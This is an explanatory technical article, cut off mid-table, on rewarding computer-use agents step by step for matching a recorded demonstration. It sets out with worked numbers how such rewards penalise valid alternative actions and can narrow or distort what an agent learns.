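# Rewarding agent steps for matching a demonstration when many paths are correct

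## How a demonstration becomes a step reward, and why many paths can be correct

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in software for a person. It may click and type in a web browser or phone app, or call software tools directly. Most current agents run on a language model that can also read screenshots. One way to train such a model is to use recordings of people or stronger agents doing similar tasks, and reward the model at each step for doing what the recording shows. This reward is easy to compute, but tasks in software usually have more than one correct solution, and the reward can miss correct steps that differ from the recording.

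A user gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent receives an observation, typically a screenshot or the text of a page, and chooses an action, such as clicking at some coordinates, typing text or calling a tool. The software carries out the action, the screen changes, and the loop repeats with a new observation until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the observation from the full state of the machine, which also includes every program running behind the visible window. Because one screenshot leaves out so much, agents usually also receive a history of earlier steps. The agent's policy is the rule that turns the instruction, observation and history into an action, and training changes this policy.

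An outcome reward scores the finished task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up for agents that work in a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning windows, buttons and menus. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 at every step before that, over runs of 50 to 200 steps. That single number does not directly show which actions helped, a gap that *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) aims to fill. A step reward scores each action separately.

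### From one recording to many training prompts

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of screens or tool outputs, together with the actions that a human or expert agent took in response. Developers turn each step into a training prompt containing the instruction, the history so far and the current screen. The agent proposes the next action, and the demonstrator's action serves as the answer key. Each of these steps is called a logged state, because the agent's proposed action is never carried out. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) obtained 81,000 such steps from about 9,000 recordings, most of them on phones. For reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards, it used a more balanced set of 40,000 steps.

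The agent answers each prompt separately. If its first action differs from the demonstrator's, the second prompt still shows the screen the demonstrator reached, because there is no recording of where the agent's action would have led. The method in *UI-S1* (2025) lets the agent carry its own history from step to step, but the next recorded screen is still available only when the agent's action matches the demonstrated one.

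*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule for deciding whether an agent's action in a phone app matches the demonstration. The agent earns one point if its action is of the right type, such as a click, scroll or text entry. If the type is right, it can earn a second point for the details. The rule allows leeway only for clicks, which can land anywhere inside the box that annotators drew around the demonstrated target. A scroll must go in the same direction as the demonstrator's, and typed text must be identical. An action that earns both points is an exact match.

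### Four sources of multiplicity

The flight-search form, an old test for web agents, illustrates the difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a copy of the Alaska Airlines mobile search page. In the basic version, the goal named two airports and two dates. Suppose the instruction is to find the cheapest return flight from Tampa to Seattle, leaving on the 6th and returning on the 16th. The demonstrator fills in the four fields from top to bottom (origin, destination, departure date, return date), presses Search and selects the cheapest flight. That makes six steps, and so six prompts. Counting each field as one action is a simplification, because the copied page had date pickers and autocomplete menus and typically took at least 11 actions.

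An action is valid if it moves the task forward and the task can still be completed correctly afterward. At most points in this small task, several actions are valid, for four reasons.

The first is *order*. None of the four fields depends on another, so the agent can equally well start with the return date. Liu and colleagues gave a reward on this page for the fraction of correct fields in the submitted form, regardless of the order in which they were filled. A matching reward treats entering the return date as a mistake at the first logged state, although the same action is the target three prompts later. Some evaluations also use a fixed order. The benchmark in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) supplies one reference path per task. When a task requires the agent to compare several items, a template fixes the order in which that path visits them, and the paper acknowledges that other valid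 solutions may exist, some equally short.

A different *route* passes through different screens. The demonstrator may reach the search form by opening the site's menu and choosing "Flights", while the agent types the form's address into the browser. Routes can differ in length, which makes them harder to compare than orders. If the menus take three actions and the address takes one, the steps can't be paired one to one.

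*Equivalent actions* start from the same screen and have the same effect. For example, pressing Enter in the last field may do exactly what the Search button does. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiteGUI* that desktop programs commonly offer one command as a keyboard shortcut, a toolbar icon and a context menu entry. The boundary between equivalent actions and routes is loose. In another of their examples, a user can open a file by double-clicking it or by selecting it and then pressing Enter, which takes two actions instead of one.

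Finally, two actions may have the same type and target but different *arguments*, the content that goes with the action. In a free-text search box, "cheap flights Tampa Seattle" and "flights from Tampa to Seattle" are two wordings of one query. Agents that call tools instead of operating a screen have the same problem. In an example from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the agent calls a flight-search tool with a departure city, a destination and a date. Whether "New York City" would work as well as "New York" depends on how the tool parses its input.

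Some reward rules allow different wording. *HiconAgent* (2025) accepts typed text when its F1 score against the demonstrator's text, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. If the overlap is counted in whole words, the two queries above share three words and score 0.67, so the agent gets credit. But "SEA" against "Seattle" scores 0, which is a false negative (a valid action that the reward scores as wrong) on any site that accepts airport codes. "Flights from Seattle to Tampa" scores 1 even though it reverses the journey, which is a false positive (a wrong action that the reward scores as right). A looser rule can therefore reduce false negatives but add false positives.

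### The flight form in numbers

Differences in order alone can greatly lower a matching score, even when every action is correct. Four independent fields can be filled in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Suppose an agent always enters the right value and has no preference among the empty fields. At the first logged state, it picks the demonstrator's field with probability 1/4. The second prompt shows that field already filled, whatever the agent did, so the probability rises to 1/3, then to 1/2, and at the last field to 1. On average, the agent matches 52% of the steps. Its chance of matching all four, and so reproducing the whole order, is 1 in 24, or 4.2%.

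If the last two steps, Search and the choice of flight, each have only one valid action, including them raises the mean to 68% over all six steps.

An agent that always fills the fields in the same order can score higher or lower than this. One that works from top to bottom, like the demonstrator, matches at every field and scores 100%, while one that always fills the lowest empty field matches only at the last and scores 25%. Both complete the task every time, so the difference in their scores reflects only whether they share the demonstrator's habits. You also can't tell from a score of 52% alone whether an agent fills fields in its own order or types wrong dates about half the time.

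Longer forms make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues also used a harder version of the page with six to seven fields. If seven fields are independent, an agent with no preferred order matches the demonstrated step 37% of the time on average and reproduces the full order once in 5,040 attempts. Dependencies between fields reduce the problem by ruling out some orders. If the site in the four-field example unlocks the return date only after the user has set the departure date, 12 of the 24 orders remain. How much a matching reward understates an agent's performance therefore depends on how many orders each screen allows.

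### How the reward changes the agent

A low score would be a mere nuisance if it served only for reporting. In training it decides what the agent becomes. Much of the work on agents uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics problems. The older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model produces a group of G answers to the same prompt, the reward rule scores each one, and the group's average takes the place of the estimate. The advantage of answer *i* is

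A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of that answer and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, while other terms in the method limit how far one update can go.

For an agent trained on demonstrations, the prompt is a logged state and the answers are candidate actions, which Qu and colleagues sample 16 at a time. Suppose the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If the agent without preferences is in the first logged state of the flight form and its 16 answers divide evenly among the four fields, 4 match and 12 do not. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each match has an advantage of +1.73 and each valid alternative (a valid action other than the demonstrated one) has an advantage of −0.58.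 The same calculation for the other states, with each group split in proportion to the probabilities, gives the following.

| Fields already filled | Valid fields left | Share of answers that match | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a valid alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1/4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (none exists) |

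The agent had nothing to learn here, but three of the four prompts push it towards the demonstrator's order. If the rule had credited every valid field, all 16 rewards would have been equal, every advantage would have been 0, and the prompt would not have changed the agent.

Partial credit does not help in this case. Under the two-point rule of Qu and colleagues, typing the right date into a different field earns the point for action type but not the point for text, so this valid alternative gets 1 and the demonstrated action gets 2. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared point, so the advantages are the same as those in the table.

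*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes dividing by the standard deviation, showing that it gives different prompts different weight in training. For example, a single match among 16 answers would have an advantage of +3.87. Without the division, advantages would be smaller but keep their signs, so the valid alternative at the first logged state would still be negative, at −0.25.

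### Three ways to label a step

The three labeling methods compared here define a correct step differently. *Exact match* credits an action only if its type and all its arguments agree with the demonstrated action, within a fixed tolerance. It requires only the recording. Yang and colleagues call such a reward partially verifiable because a match is good evidence that an action is valid, but an action that doesn't match may still be valid.

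*Equivalence* credits an action that matches any accepted solution. Wu and colleagues attach to a logged state a valid-action set, which lists several actions that annotators accepted as correct there. They compare the agent's action with each entry and keep the highest score. In the flight form, an agent that starts with the return date would get credit if the set included all four fields, but might not if the annotators had included only two. Wu and colleagues describe their sets as a finite approximation of the valid actions.

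*Outcome* labeling ignores the demonstrator's choice and scores a step by what it led to. *GUI-PRA* (2025) defines a valid sequence of actions as one whose final state passes a success check, so any order or route that reaches such a state counts. The simplest version gives every step the result of the whole run. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) describes training in live environments where a successful run earns 1 and a failed one 0, with a separate penalty for malformed actions, and the total sets the learning signal for every step. An agent that starts with the return date then gets full credit if it ends up with the right flight. If it selects the wrong flight at the end, its correct first step is scored as a failure too, and an agent that mistypes a date and later corrects it gets credit for the typing error. Labeling a step more precisely would require continuing the task from that step in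 a working copy of the software, several times if chance affects the result.

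## The case for rewarding agreement with a demonstration

An outcome reward can train an agent only if some of its attempts succeed. On a hard task, a weak model may fail every time, and when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, GRPO has no signal to train on. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) base their case for a demonstration-matching reward on such tasks. They argue that these tasks are increasingly common where a solution takes many steps, because one wrong step can derail everything after it. Penalizing every failure does not solve the problem, because it also penalizes the correct steps.

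A rough calculation illustrates the gap between rewarding completed tasks and rewarding single steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each one right nine times out of ten, and it can't recover from a mistake. It then completes about 0.5% of its attempts, and a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 8% of the time. If only completed tasks are rewarded, the agent learns nothing from the other 92% of groups. Now suppose the reward is instead applied to 16 answers to a single logged state that has one valid action. The group contains both right and wrong answers 81% of the time. The gap is narrower for real agents, which can correct some of their mistakes.

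Outcome rewards also require an environment in which to run the task. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *From Novice to Expert*, note that the steps within a live run can't be done in parallel, because each must wait for the software to respond to the one before. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, shows how much infrastructure this can take at scale. Its developers run up to 10,000 simulated environments at once and more than 100 physical phones, with a scheduler that tracks the health of each device, account and network connection. They still find it slow to write and validate the programs that check whether a task succeeded. A matching reward needs only the recordings and a short comparison program.

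The same developers also train on single actions, in a stage they call Action RL, for reasons other than cost. A single wrong action can leave the interface in a state that spoils later decisions, and imitating successful demonstrations doesn't explicitly suppress a model's recurring errors. The stage combines rewards for individual actions with training data built around those errors, such as clicking a similar icon near the right one or picking the oldest item when the task asks for the newest.

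The reward is also fairly reliable when it gives credit, because developers usually keep only recordings of successful runs. The programming recordings that Deng, Hsu and colleagues used all ended in a verified fix, and Deng, Dou and colleagues kept GPT-4's answers to multi-step questions only when the final answer was exactly right. A successful run can still contain detours and lucky accidents, so success doesn't guarantee that every step was good, but it is a good reason to trust a match. The matching action may even meet a requirement that the instruction didn't state.

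The reward marks some valid alternatives as wrong, but a defender can reply that an agent needs only one way of doing a task. An agent that fills in the flight form in the demonstrator's order still completes it. On this view, these false negatives waste some training but don't teach the agent bad behavior. The reply is strongest where the agent can follow the demonstrator's route to the end, and weaker where it may reach a screen the demonstrator never saw.

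### Checking type, text and coordinates

Two systems from 2026 show how much the tolerances can vary when a reward checks an action's type and details. *MAGA* (2026) combines a phone agent, a desktop agent and a web agent into one model, and uses a pass-or-fail rule to sort the model's answers during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileForge*, train phone agents with a graded reward:

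R = 0.2 × (type is right) + 0.8 × (type is right) × (score for the details)

The score for the details runs from 0 to 1, and an answer the program can't parse earns 0. The table compares the main rules. In the click rule for *MobileForge*, d is the distance between the click and the recorded point on a screen scaled to 1,000 by 1,000 units.

| Action | *MAGA*: passes if | *MobileForge*: score for the details |
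|---|---|---|
| Click | the distance is at most 0.07 of the shorter screen side | 1 inside the target's box, falling with distance outside it; if the target is only a point, 1 − d/50, but never below 0 |
| Drag or swipe | both ends of a drag are within 0.14 of the shorter side | 1 if the swipe direction matches, otherwise 0 |
| Typed text | it is identical or the word overlap (F1) is above 0.5 | the F1 score itself |
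| App name | same rule as for typed text | 1 if identical, partial credit if one name contains the other |
| Keys | identical, ignoring spaces at either end | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 |

The click tolerance in *MAGA* is about 76 pixels in every direction on a screen whose shorter side is 1,080 pixels. If desktop toolbar icons are 32 pixels apart, a click two icons to the left or right of the correct one passes. Confusing neighboring icons is one of the recurring errors that Action RL targets, but such clicks would pass under this rule. Checking whether the click falls inside the target's box avoids the problem, but someone has to record the boxes.

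A graded score has a different weakness, which comes from how GRPO compares answers. Suppose the target is a single point and all five answers hit the right button, three of them 5 units from the point and two 10 units away. Their rewards are 0.92 and 0.84. GRPO gives the closer clicks an advantage of +0.82 and the others −1.22. Training then discourages two correct clicks as strongly as if they had missed the button and earned nothing.

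Training results for these rules are mixed. *MAGA* trained models on 343,000 logged steps and tested them on live phone, desktop and web tasks. The larger model's average success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5% with GRPO and a matching reward, and to 48.3% with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the recorded responses directly. The smaller model reached 15.3% with GRPO and 21.8% with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning was clearly better with this many recordings, but GRPO sampled only four answers per prompt and every method made one pass through the data, so a longer GRPO run might have done better.

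The method proposed in *MAGA* did better still, at 51.2%, and it uses matching differently. A specialist "teacher" model for each kind of device assigns probabilities to the words of the agent's answer, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's. The matching rule only determines where to apply this correction. If the answer passes, training applies no correction. If the type is right but the details are wrong, the words that make up the action count double. If the type is wrong, only the word for the type counts double, and training ignores the details. A valid alternative that fails the rule can therefore still become more likely if the teacher gives it a high probability. However, the teacher receives a hint naming the demonstrated type, so it would probably give a low probability to a keyboard shortcut in place of a demonstrated click.

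Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that training with the reward worked slightly better than imitation. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live phone tasks, their starting model completed 47 at the first attempt. After training on data from 900 generated tasks, it completed 59 with GRPO and 55 with supervised fine-tuning. With data from 200 generated tasks, it completed 55 and 53, respectively. Both comparisons used far less data than the one in *MAGA*. The 200-task setting yielded 1,910 training steps.

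Another difference was that the reference actions came from the agent's own attempts in real apps, not from an expert. A critic model judged each step, and the approved steps of the best attempt became the reference actions. Even a failed attempt could contribute if some of its steps were reasonable. In a check against reference labels, 85% of the steps approved by a critic based on Gemini 3.1 Pro were reasonable, compared with only 65% for a critic based on a small open model. Yet agents trained with either critic on the 200-task setting completed 52 of the 116 tasks at the first attempt. Agreement seems to be a useful reward even when many of the reference actions are wrong, although a test of this size could easily hide a modest difference between the critics.

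### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

Deng, Hsu and colleagues apply matching to mathematics and programming in a method they call Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL). Each of the expert's steps, or "actions", is a piece of text, either a short passage of working in mathematics or a command in programming. As with screen recordings, the model has to produce the expert's next step in response to each prompt, and a solution of N steps gives N − 1 prompts.

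The model first writes private reasoning and then commits to a step. Only the step counts towards the reward, which is the similarity ratio

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and M is the total length of the stretches that the two have in common. To find M, the program looks for the longest unbroken stretch that appears in both texts, then repeats the search to the left and to the right of it. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

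Because the reward doesn't score the reasoning, the model doesn't have to think in the expert's words. This is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning, which can lead a small model to copy long solutions without learning to reason. The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1,000 hard problems with solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. The table gives the reported averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

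| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on R1's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting partway through R1's solutions | 26.6 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on final solutions, then outcome reward | 17.4 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

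Imitation made the model clearly worse here, and the outcome reward alone barely changed it, as expected from the argument about hard tasks. SRL improved the model, and following it with an outcome reward gave the best result. This order makes sense because matching first gets the model to succeed on some attempts, which the outcome reward can then reinforce. The same sequence raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 16.4% to 19.5%, compared with 17.7% for the outcome reward alone.

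SRL's lead over the other methods is narrower than the table suggests. The table gives SRL an average of 27.6%, but its seven individual scores average 26.9%. That is only 0.3 points above the method that starts the model near the end of R1's solution and gradually moves the start back. That method also uses demonstrations, but it rewards only the final answer, not each step's similarity to the expert's. Two of the test sets contain only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises the score on either by 3.3 points.

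SRL also depends on leaving out many prompts. If the rewards within a group barely differ, it discards the group and samples another. Without this filter the average was 24.7%, practically the same as for the untrained model. The click example suggests one reason. Dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in wording into full-sized advantages, and the filter removes groups with only tiny differences. Splitting solutions into steps also helped, as comparing the whole solution with the expert's at once gave 25.9%.

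Deng, Hsu and colleagues found that results improved when the prompt included the title of the expert's next step, such as "Coprime Pairs". The title indicates which of several reasonable steps the expert chose, so the model is less likely to lose reward by choosing a different one. A recording of clicks has no such titles unless someone adds them.

For programming, the researchers took 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software bugs and split them into 134,000 steps. They tested the trained model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public code. When given the files that needed repair, the model fixed 14.8% of the bugs, compared with 5.8% for the starting model and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, another group's fine-tuned version of the same starting model. When it also had to find the files, the figures were 8.6%, 3.2% and 4.2%.

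These are large relative gains, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before the Claude model used for the new recordings existed, so the two models learned from different data, and some of the gain may come from better recordings. A fairer test would fine-tune the starting model on the same 5,000 recordings. The paper doesn't report an outcome-trained model for programming either, and says such training is difficult because environments are slow and fixes take a long time to check.

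### What text similarity measures

The ratio 2M/T measures how much text two steps share, not whether they do the same thing. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 1042. The demonstrated action is `delete_order(id=1042)`, but the agent calls `delete_order(id=1043)`. Each call has 21 characters and they differ in one, so M is 20, T is 42 and the similarity is about 0.95. The agent receives almost the full reward for deleting someone else's order.

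A more careful agent might call `get_order(id=1042)` to look at the order before deleting it. That call shares 17 characters with the demonstrated one and scores 0.87. In a group of the demonstrated call, the wrong deletion and the look-up, the mean score is 0.94. GRPO gives the wrong deletion an advantage of +0.21 and the look-up −1.32, so training makes the harmful deletion more likely and the harmless look-up less likely.

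The opposite error is just as easy to produce. These two commands both display lines 10 to 20 of a file:

`sed -n 10,20p db.py`

`cat db.py | head -20 | tail -11`

The longest stretch they share is the file name and the space before it. Nothing else matches on either side, so M is 6, T is 50 and the similarity is 0.24. A programming agent that reads exactly the right lines, but in a different way from the demonstration, gets about a quarter of the reward that the wrong deletion got.

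These scores come from comparing the texts character by character, as the Python matcher used for SRL does with plain strings. Comparing whole words would change the scores but would not solve the problem. A stricter rule could treat the tool's name and each argument as separate fields and require ID numbers to be identical. The wrong deletion would then lose its credit for the argument. The two file commands would still not match, because comparing their wording cannot show that they have the same effect. Deng, Hsu and colleagues leave the effect of other similarity functions to future work.

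The examples don't contradict the reported gains. In most cases, a weak model's step probably differs from an expert's by more than one digit, and then more shared text may well mean a better step. The danger is greatest when the result depends mostly on a single character, as in actions that involve account numbers, dates, amounts or file paths.

### Learning to tell the expert from the agent

A reward can also come from a model that has learned what expert behavior looks like, rather than from a fixed similarity formula. Deng, Dou and colleagues tried this in 2024 with StepAgent. They had the agent choose its own action at each state in the expert's recordings, then used the resulting pairs of expert and agent actions in two ways.

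In the *implicit* version, training directly raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the agent's. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(â|s) / π_ref(â|s)] − β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] )

where s is the situation, â is the expert's action and a is the agent's. π is the agent's current policy, π_ref is a frozen earlier copy, β controls the strength of the effect, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two actions are identical, the terms cancel and nothing changes. If they differ in any way, training favors the expert's, so a valid alternative counts as the worse action of the pair. There is no partial credit to soften this.

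The *inverse* version trains a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is log D, so it is higher for actions that the discriminator judges more likely to be the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator is retrained on the agent's new actions. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior.

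Starting from Llama-3-8B, both versions beat methods based on final results. The table shows three of the seven tests: online shopping (WebShop), household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and questions that need several searches (HotpotQA). PPO uses the final reward directly, and ETO learns from the agent's failed runs, each taken as a whole.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
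| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.6 | 67.8 | 33.0 |
| PPO, final reward | 63.2 | 67.9 | 33.2 |
| ETO | 65.7 | 73.4 | 35.2 |
| StepAgent, implicit | 67.2 | 75.5 | 38.1 |
| StepAgent, inverse | 67.6 | 76.1 | 37.8 |
| StepAgent, inverse, plus final reward | 68.0 | 76.2 | 38.9 |

Adding the final reward to the step reward raised scores by at most about a point on these tests, and the researchers left it out of their standard method because it requires live runs. This is good evidence that rewarding agreement with an expert can produce much of the improvement without those runs. The paper also reports scores for a version of StepAgent with the final reward alone, but they are identical to ETO's on all seven tests, so they add nothing to the comparison with ETO.

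On WebShop, the implicit version peaked after three rounds of training and the inverse version after seven, and then both declined. Deng, Dou and colleagues suggest that as the agent improves, it no longer provides clear contrasts between good and bad actions. Having many correct paths would produce the same pattern. Early in training, an action that differs from the expert's is usually a mistake. Later, more of these actions are valid alternatives, but training still treats them as worse than the expert's.

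A discriminator can avoid the first problem with text similarity. No expert deletes order 1043 when the customer has named 1042, so if the agent often makes this mistake, the discriminator's training data will include many examples of it, all from the agent. With enough examples the discriminator can learn that the one digit matters, but with few it may not, since almost everything else about the two calls is the same.

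For valid alternatives it only softens the problem, and the flight form shows how far. If a discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and agent actions and learns perfectly, its output is

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent)

where the two terms are the probabilities with which the expert and the agent choose that action. Suppose many people have recorded the task and choose the four fields equally often at the start, as the agent does. D is then 0.5 for every field, all the rewards are equal, and the agent stays as it is. An exact match would have given credit to only one field per recording.

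Now suppose 70% of the people start with the origin and 10% with each of the other fields. D is 0.74 for the origin and 0.29 for the rest, so the agent chooses the origin more often until it also starts there 70% of the time. Copying the group's habits does no harm here. But if nobody in the recordings ever used a particular shortcut, D is 0 for it and log D is in theory an unlimited penalty. In practice, the discriminator is imperfect and may give a rare action a higher score because it resembles a common one. With a single recording per task, it also has little data to learn from.

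*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a related method, InversePRM, which looks beyond the single action. It learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, by telling transitions in expert demonstrations from transitions in the agent's own runs. The quantity it classifies is

Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount on later steps. The difference represents what one transition contributes, while Q itself also takes account of what follows. In principle, an unfamiliar action could keep a good value if it leads back to a situation that experts handle well.

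This gives up one of the main advantages of matching. InversePRM needs no outcome reward, but it does need an environment to run in, because the agent has to carry out its actions to reach the next situation. It also collects negative examples from all earlier versions of the agent without checking whether their actions were valid, so a correct step that only the agent takes is still used in training as an example of what to avoid.

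## What happens in training when a correct step is scored as a mistake

A matching reward compares the agent's action with one correct answer, even where several exist. Yang and colleagues define the problem formally. Let A*(s) be the set of valid actions in situation s, and let ã(s) be the demonstrated action, which belongs to that set. The reward for action a is

r̃(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise

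This reward is *partially verifiable*, meaning that a reward of 1 implies that a is in A*(s), but a may still be in A*(s) when the reward is 0.

Real recordings sometimes contain wrong actions. In AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings, Yang and colleagues found errors in the action type or coordinates of roughly 20% of steps. At such a step, the agent can earn reward for a wrong action or miss it for a correct one.

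### One group of eight answers

Yang and colleagues sample eight answers to each logged state. Suppose two match the demonstration, four are valid alternatives and two are errors. As with the empty flight form, a quarter of the answers match, so the advantages in the middle column are the same. The last column shows the advantages GRPO would assign if every valid action earned a reward of 1.

| Answers | Advantage under exact match | Advantage if all valid actions earn 1 |
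|---|---|---|
| 2 matches | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 valid alternatives | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 errors | −0.58 | −1.73 |

Exact matching treats the four correct alternatives just like the two errors, so two-thirds of the total penalty falls on correct actions.

The agent can still improve at this state. As the demonstrated action becomes more likely, everything else becomes less likely, including the errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable reward and predicts that errors die out whenever

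J = TPR − FPR

is positive. TPR is the share of correct answers that earn credit, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that do. In the group above, TPR is 2/6 and FPR is 0, so J is 0.33, compared with 1 for a perfect reward. The model predicts that errors initially shrink a third as fast as they would under a perfect reward, but still disappear. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0, below which errors take over. On this view, false negatives mainly slow learning down.

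That conclusion holds for the errors but not for the valid alternatives. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an unreliable reward merely scales the training signal by J if its mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Demonstration matching does not meet this condition. If a faulty checker credited a random third of all valid answers, every valid action would earn 1/3 on average, and training would not favor any of them over the others. Exact matching has the same false-negative rate in this group, but it always rewards the demonstrated action and never rewards the alternatives, so training removes the alternatives along with the errors.

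J can also be negative at a single state. Suppose the demonstrator clicks a toolbar icon. Six of the agent's answers use a keyboard shortcut with the same effect, and two click a neighboring icon, which counts as a match because the click tolerance is loose. TPR is 0 and FPR is 1. The wrong clicks get +1.73 and the correct shortcuts get −0.58, so training makes the agent worse.

### What the reward favors when demonstrators differ

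Large collections contain recordings by many people, who may act differently on similar screens. Let q(a) be the share of demonstrators who choose action a, and π(a) the agent's probability of choosing it. A randomly drawn recording makes a the right answer with probability q(a), so the expected exact-match reward is

E[R] = Σ π(a) q(a), summed over all actions a

This is a weighted average of the demonstrators' shares, with the agent's probabilities as the weights. It reaches its maximum only when all the weight is on the largest share, so the expected reward is highest when the agent always takes the most common demonstrated action. Because the formula is linear in π, moving probability from another action to that one raises the expected reward at a constant rate.

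Supervised fine-tuning instead maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

Σ q(a) log π(a)

The logarithm falls without limit as π(a) approaches 0, so an agent receives a large penalty if it stops taking an action that people use. The maximum is at π = q, where the agent takes each action as often as the demonstrators do.

Suppose 51% of people submit the flight form with the Search button and 49% press Enter.

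| Agent's policy | Expected matching reward | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 51% button, 49% Enter | 0.5002 | −0.69 |
| 99% button, 1% Enter | 0.5098 | −2.26 |
| Always the button | 0.5100 | minus infinity |

The matching reward favors dropping the Enter key, although 49% of the demonstrators use it. The effect is weak, at less than 0.01 of reward, so a short training run might end long before the agent stops using Enter entirely. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the effect. With only these two actions, the standard deviation is the same whichever one the recording shows, so the reward still favors the action that 51% of the demonstrators use.

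*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to maximizing average reward. It proposes dividing each reward by the agent's probability of producing that outcome, which leads the agent to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Here, that would preserve the 51/49 split, but an alternative that no recording shows would still have a reward of 0, so the agent would choose it with probability 0.

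Supervised fine-tuning preserves the demonstrators' mix of actions only where the model generalizes across similar screens and can't predict which habit a given recording will show. Most logged states have only one recording, so a model that memorized each of them would learn a single action per state, whether it was trained by supervised fine-tuning or by rewards for matching.

### The cost in diversity and recovery

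An agent that always presses Search does well only while the button works. Suppose a cookie banner covers the button, but pressing Enter still submits the form. An agent that presses Enter one time in ten has a 65% chance of trying it within ten attempts. If training has reduced that rate to one time in a thousand, the chance is 1%. A capable agent may read the screen and change its plan, but it is more likely to do so if it still sometimes presses Enter.

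Yang and colleagues similarly argue that concentrating on the demonstrator's choices weakens recovery, and that one early mistake can take the agent to a screen the recordings don't cover. They illustrate the danger using a state with one demonstrated action, one valid alternative and one error. Agent A chooses these with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and Agent B with 40%, 10% and 50%. B matches the demonstration twice as often as A, but its action is valid only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for A.

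The example proves that a matching score can rise while an agent gets worse, but it does not show that training would turn A into B. If training raises the probability of A's demonstrated action to 40% and lowers the other two proportionally, the correct alternative ends up at 52.5% and the error at 7.5%, so the agent is right 92.5% of the time. At states the recordings cover, the agent is more likely to lose variety than accuracy, and the damage appears at other states.

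Training may narrow the range of correct steps a model uses even when every correct step is rewarded. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on very simple text models from eight random starting points, using a reward of 1 or 0. In every case, nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed.

### Staying close to the starting model

One reply keeps the single demonstration but limits how far training can move the agent. Yang and colleagues train in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without written reasoning. By default, the words that describe the action count double and the click coordinates count four times, because long reasoning had made the model's clicks less accurate. The second stage uses GRPO with a matching reward and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model that the first stage produced:

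β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when the current policy π equals the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often omit this penalty when they train models on mathematics.

The next table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of results give the share of steps on which the agent matched the demonstration on its first attempt and at least once in four attempts, measured on 398 logged steps from a cleaned version of AndroidControl. The last column gives the success rate in live runs on AndroidWorld, where 115 of the 116 tasks would start.

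| Training | Match, first attempt (%) | Match, one of four (%) | Live success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 50.8 | 3.5 |
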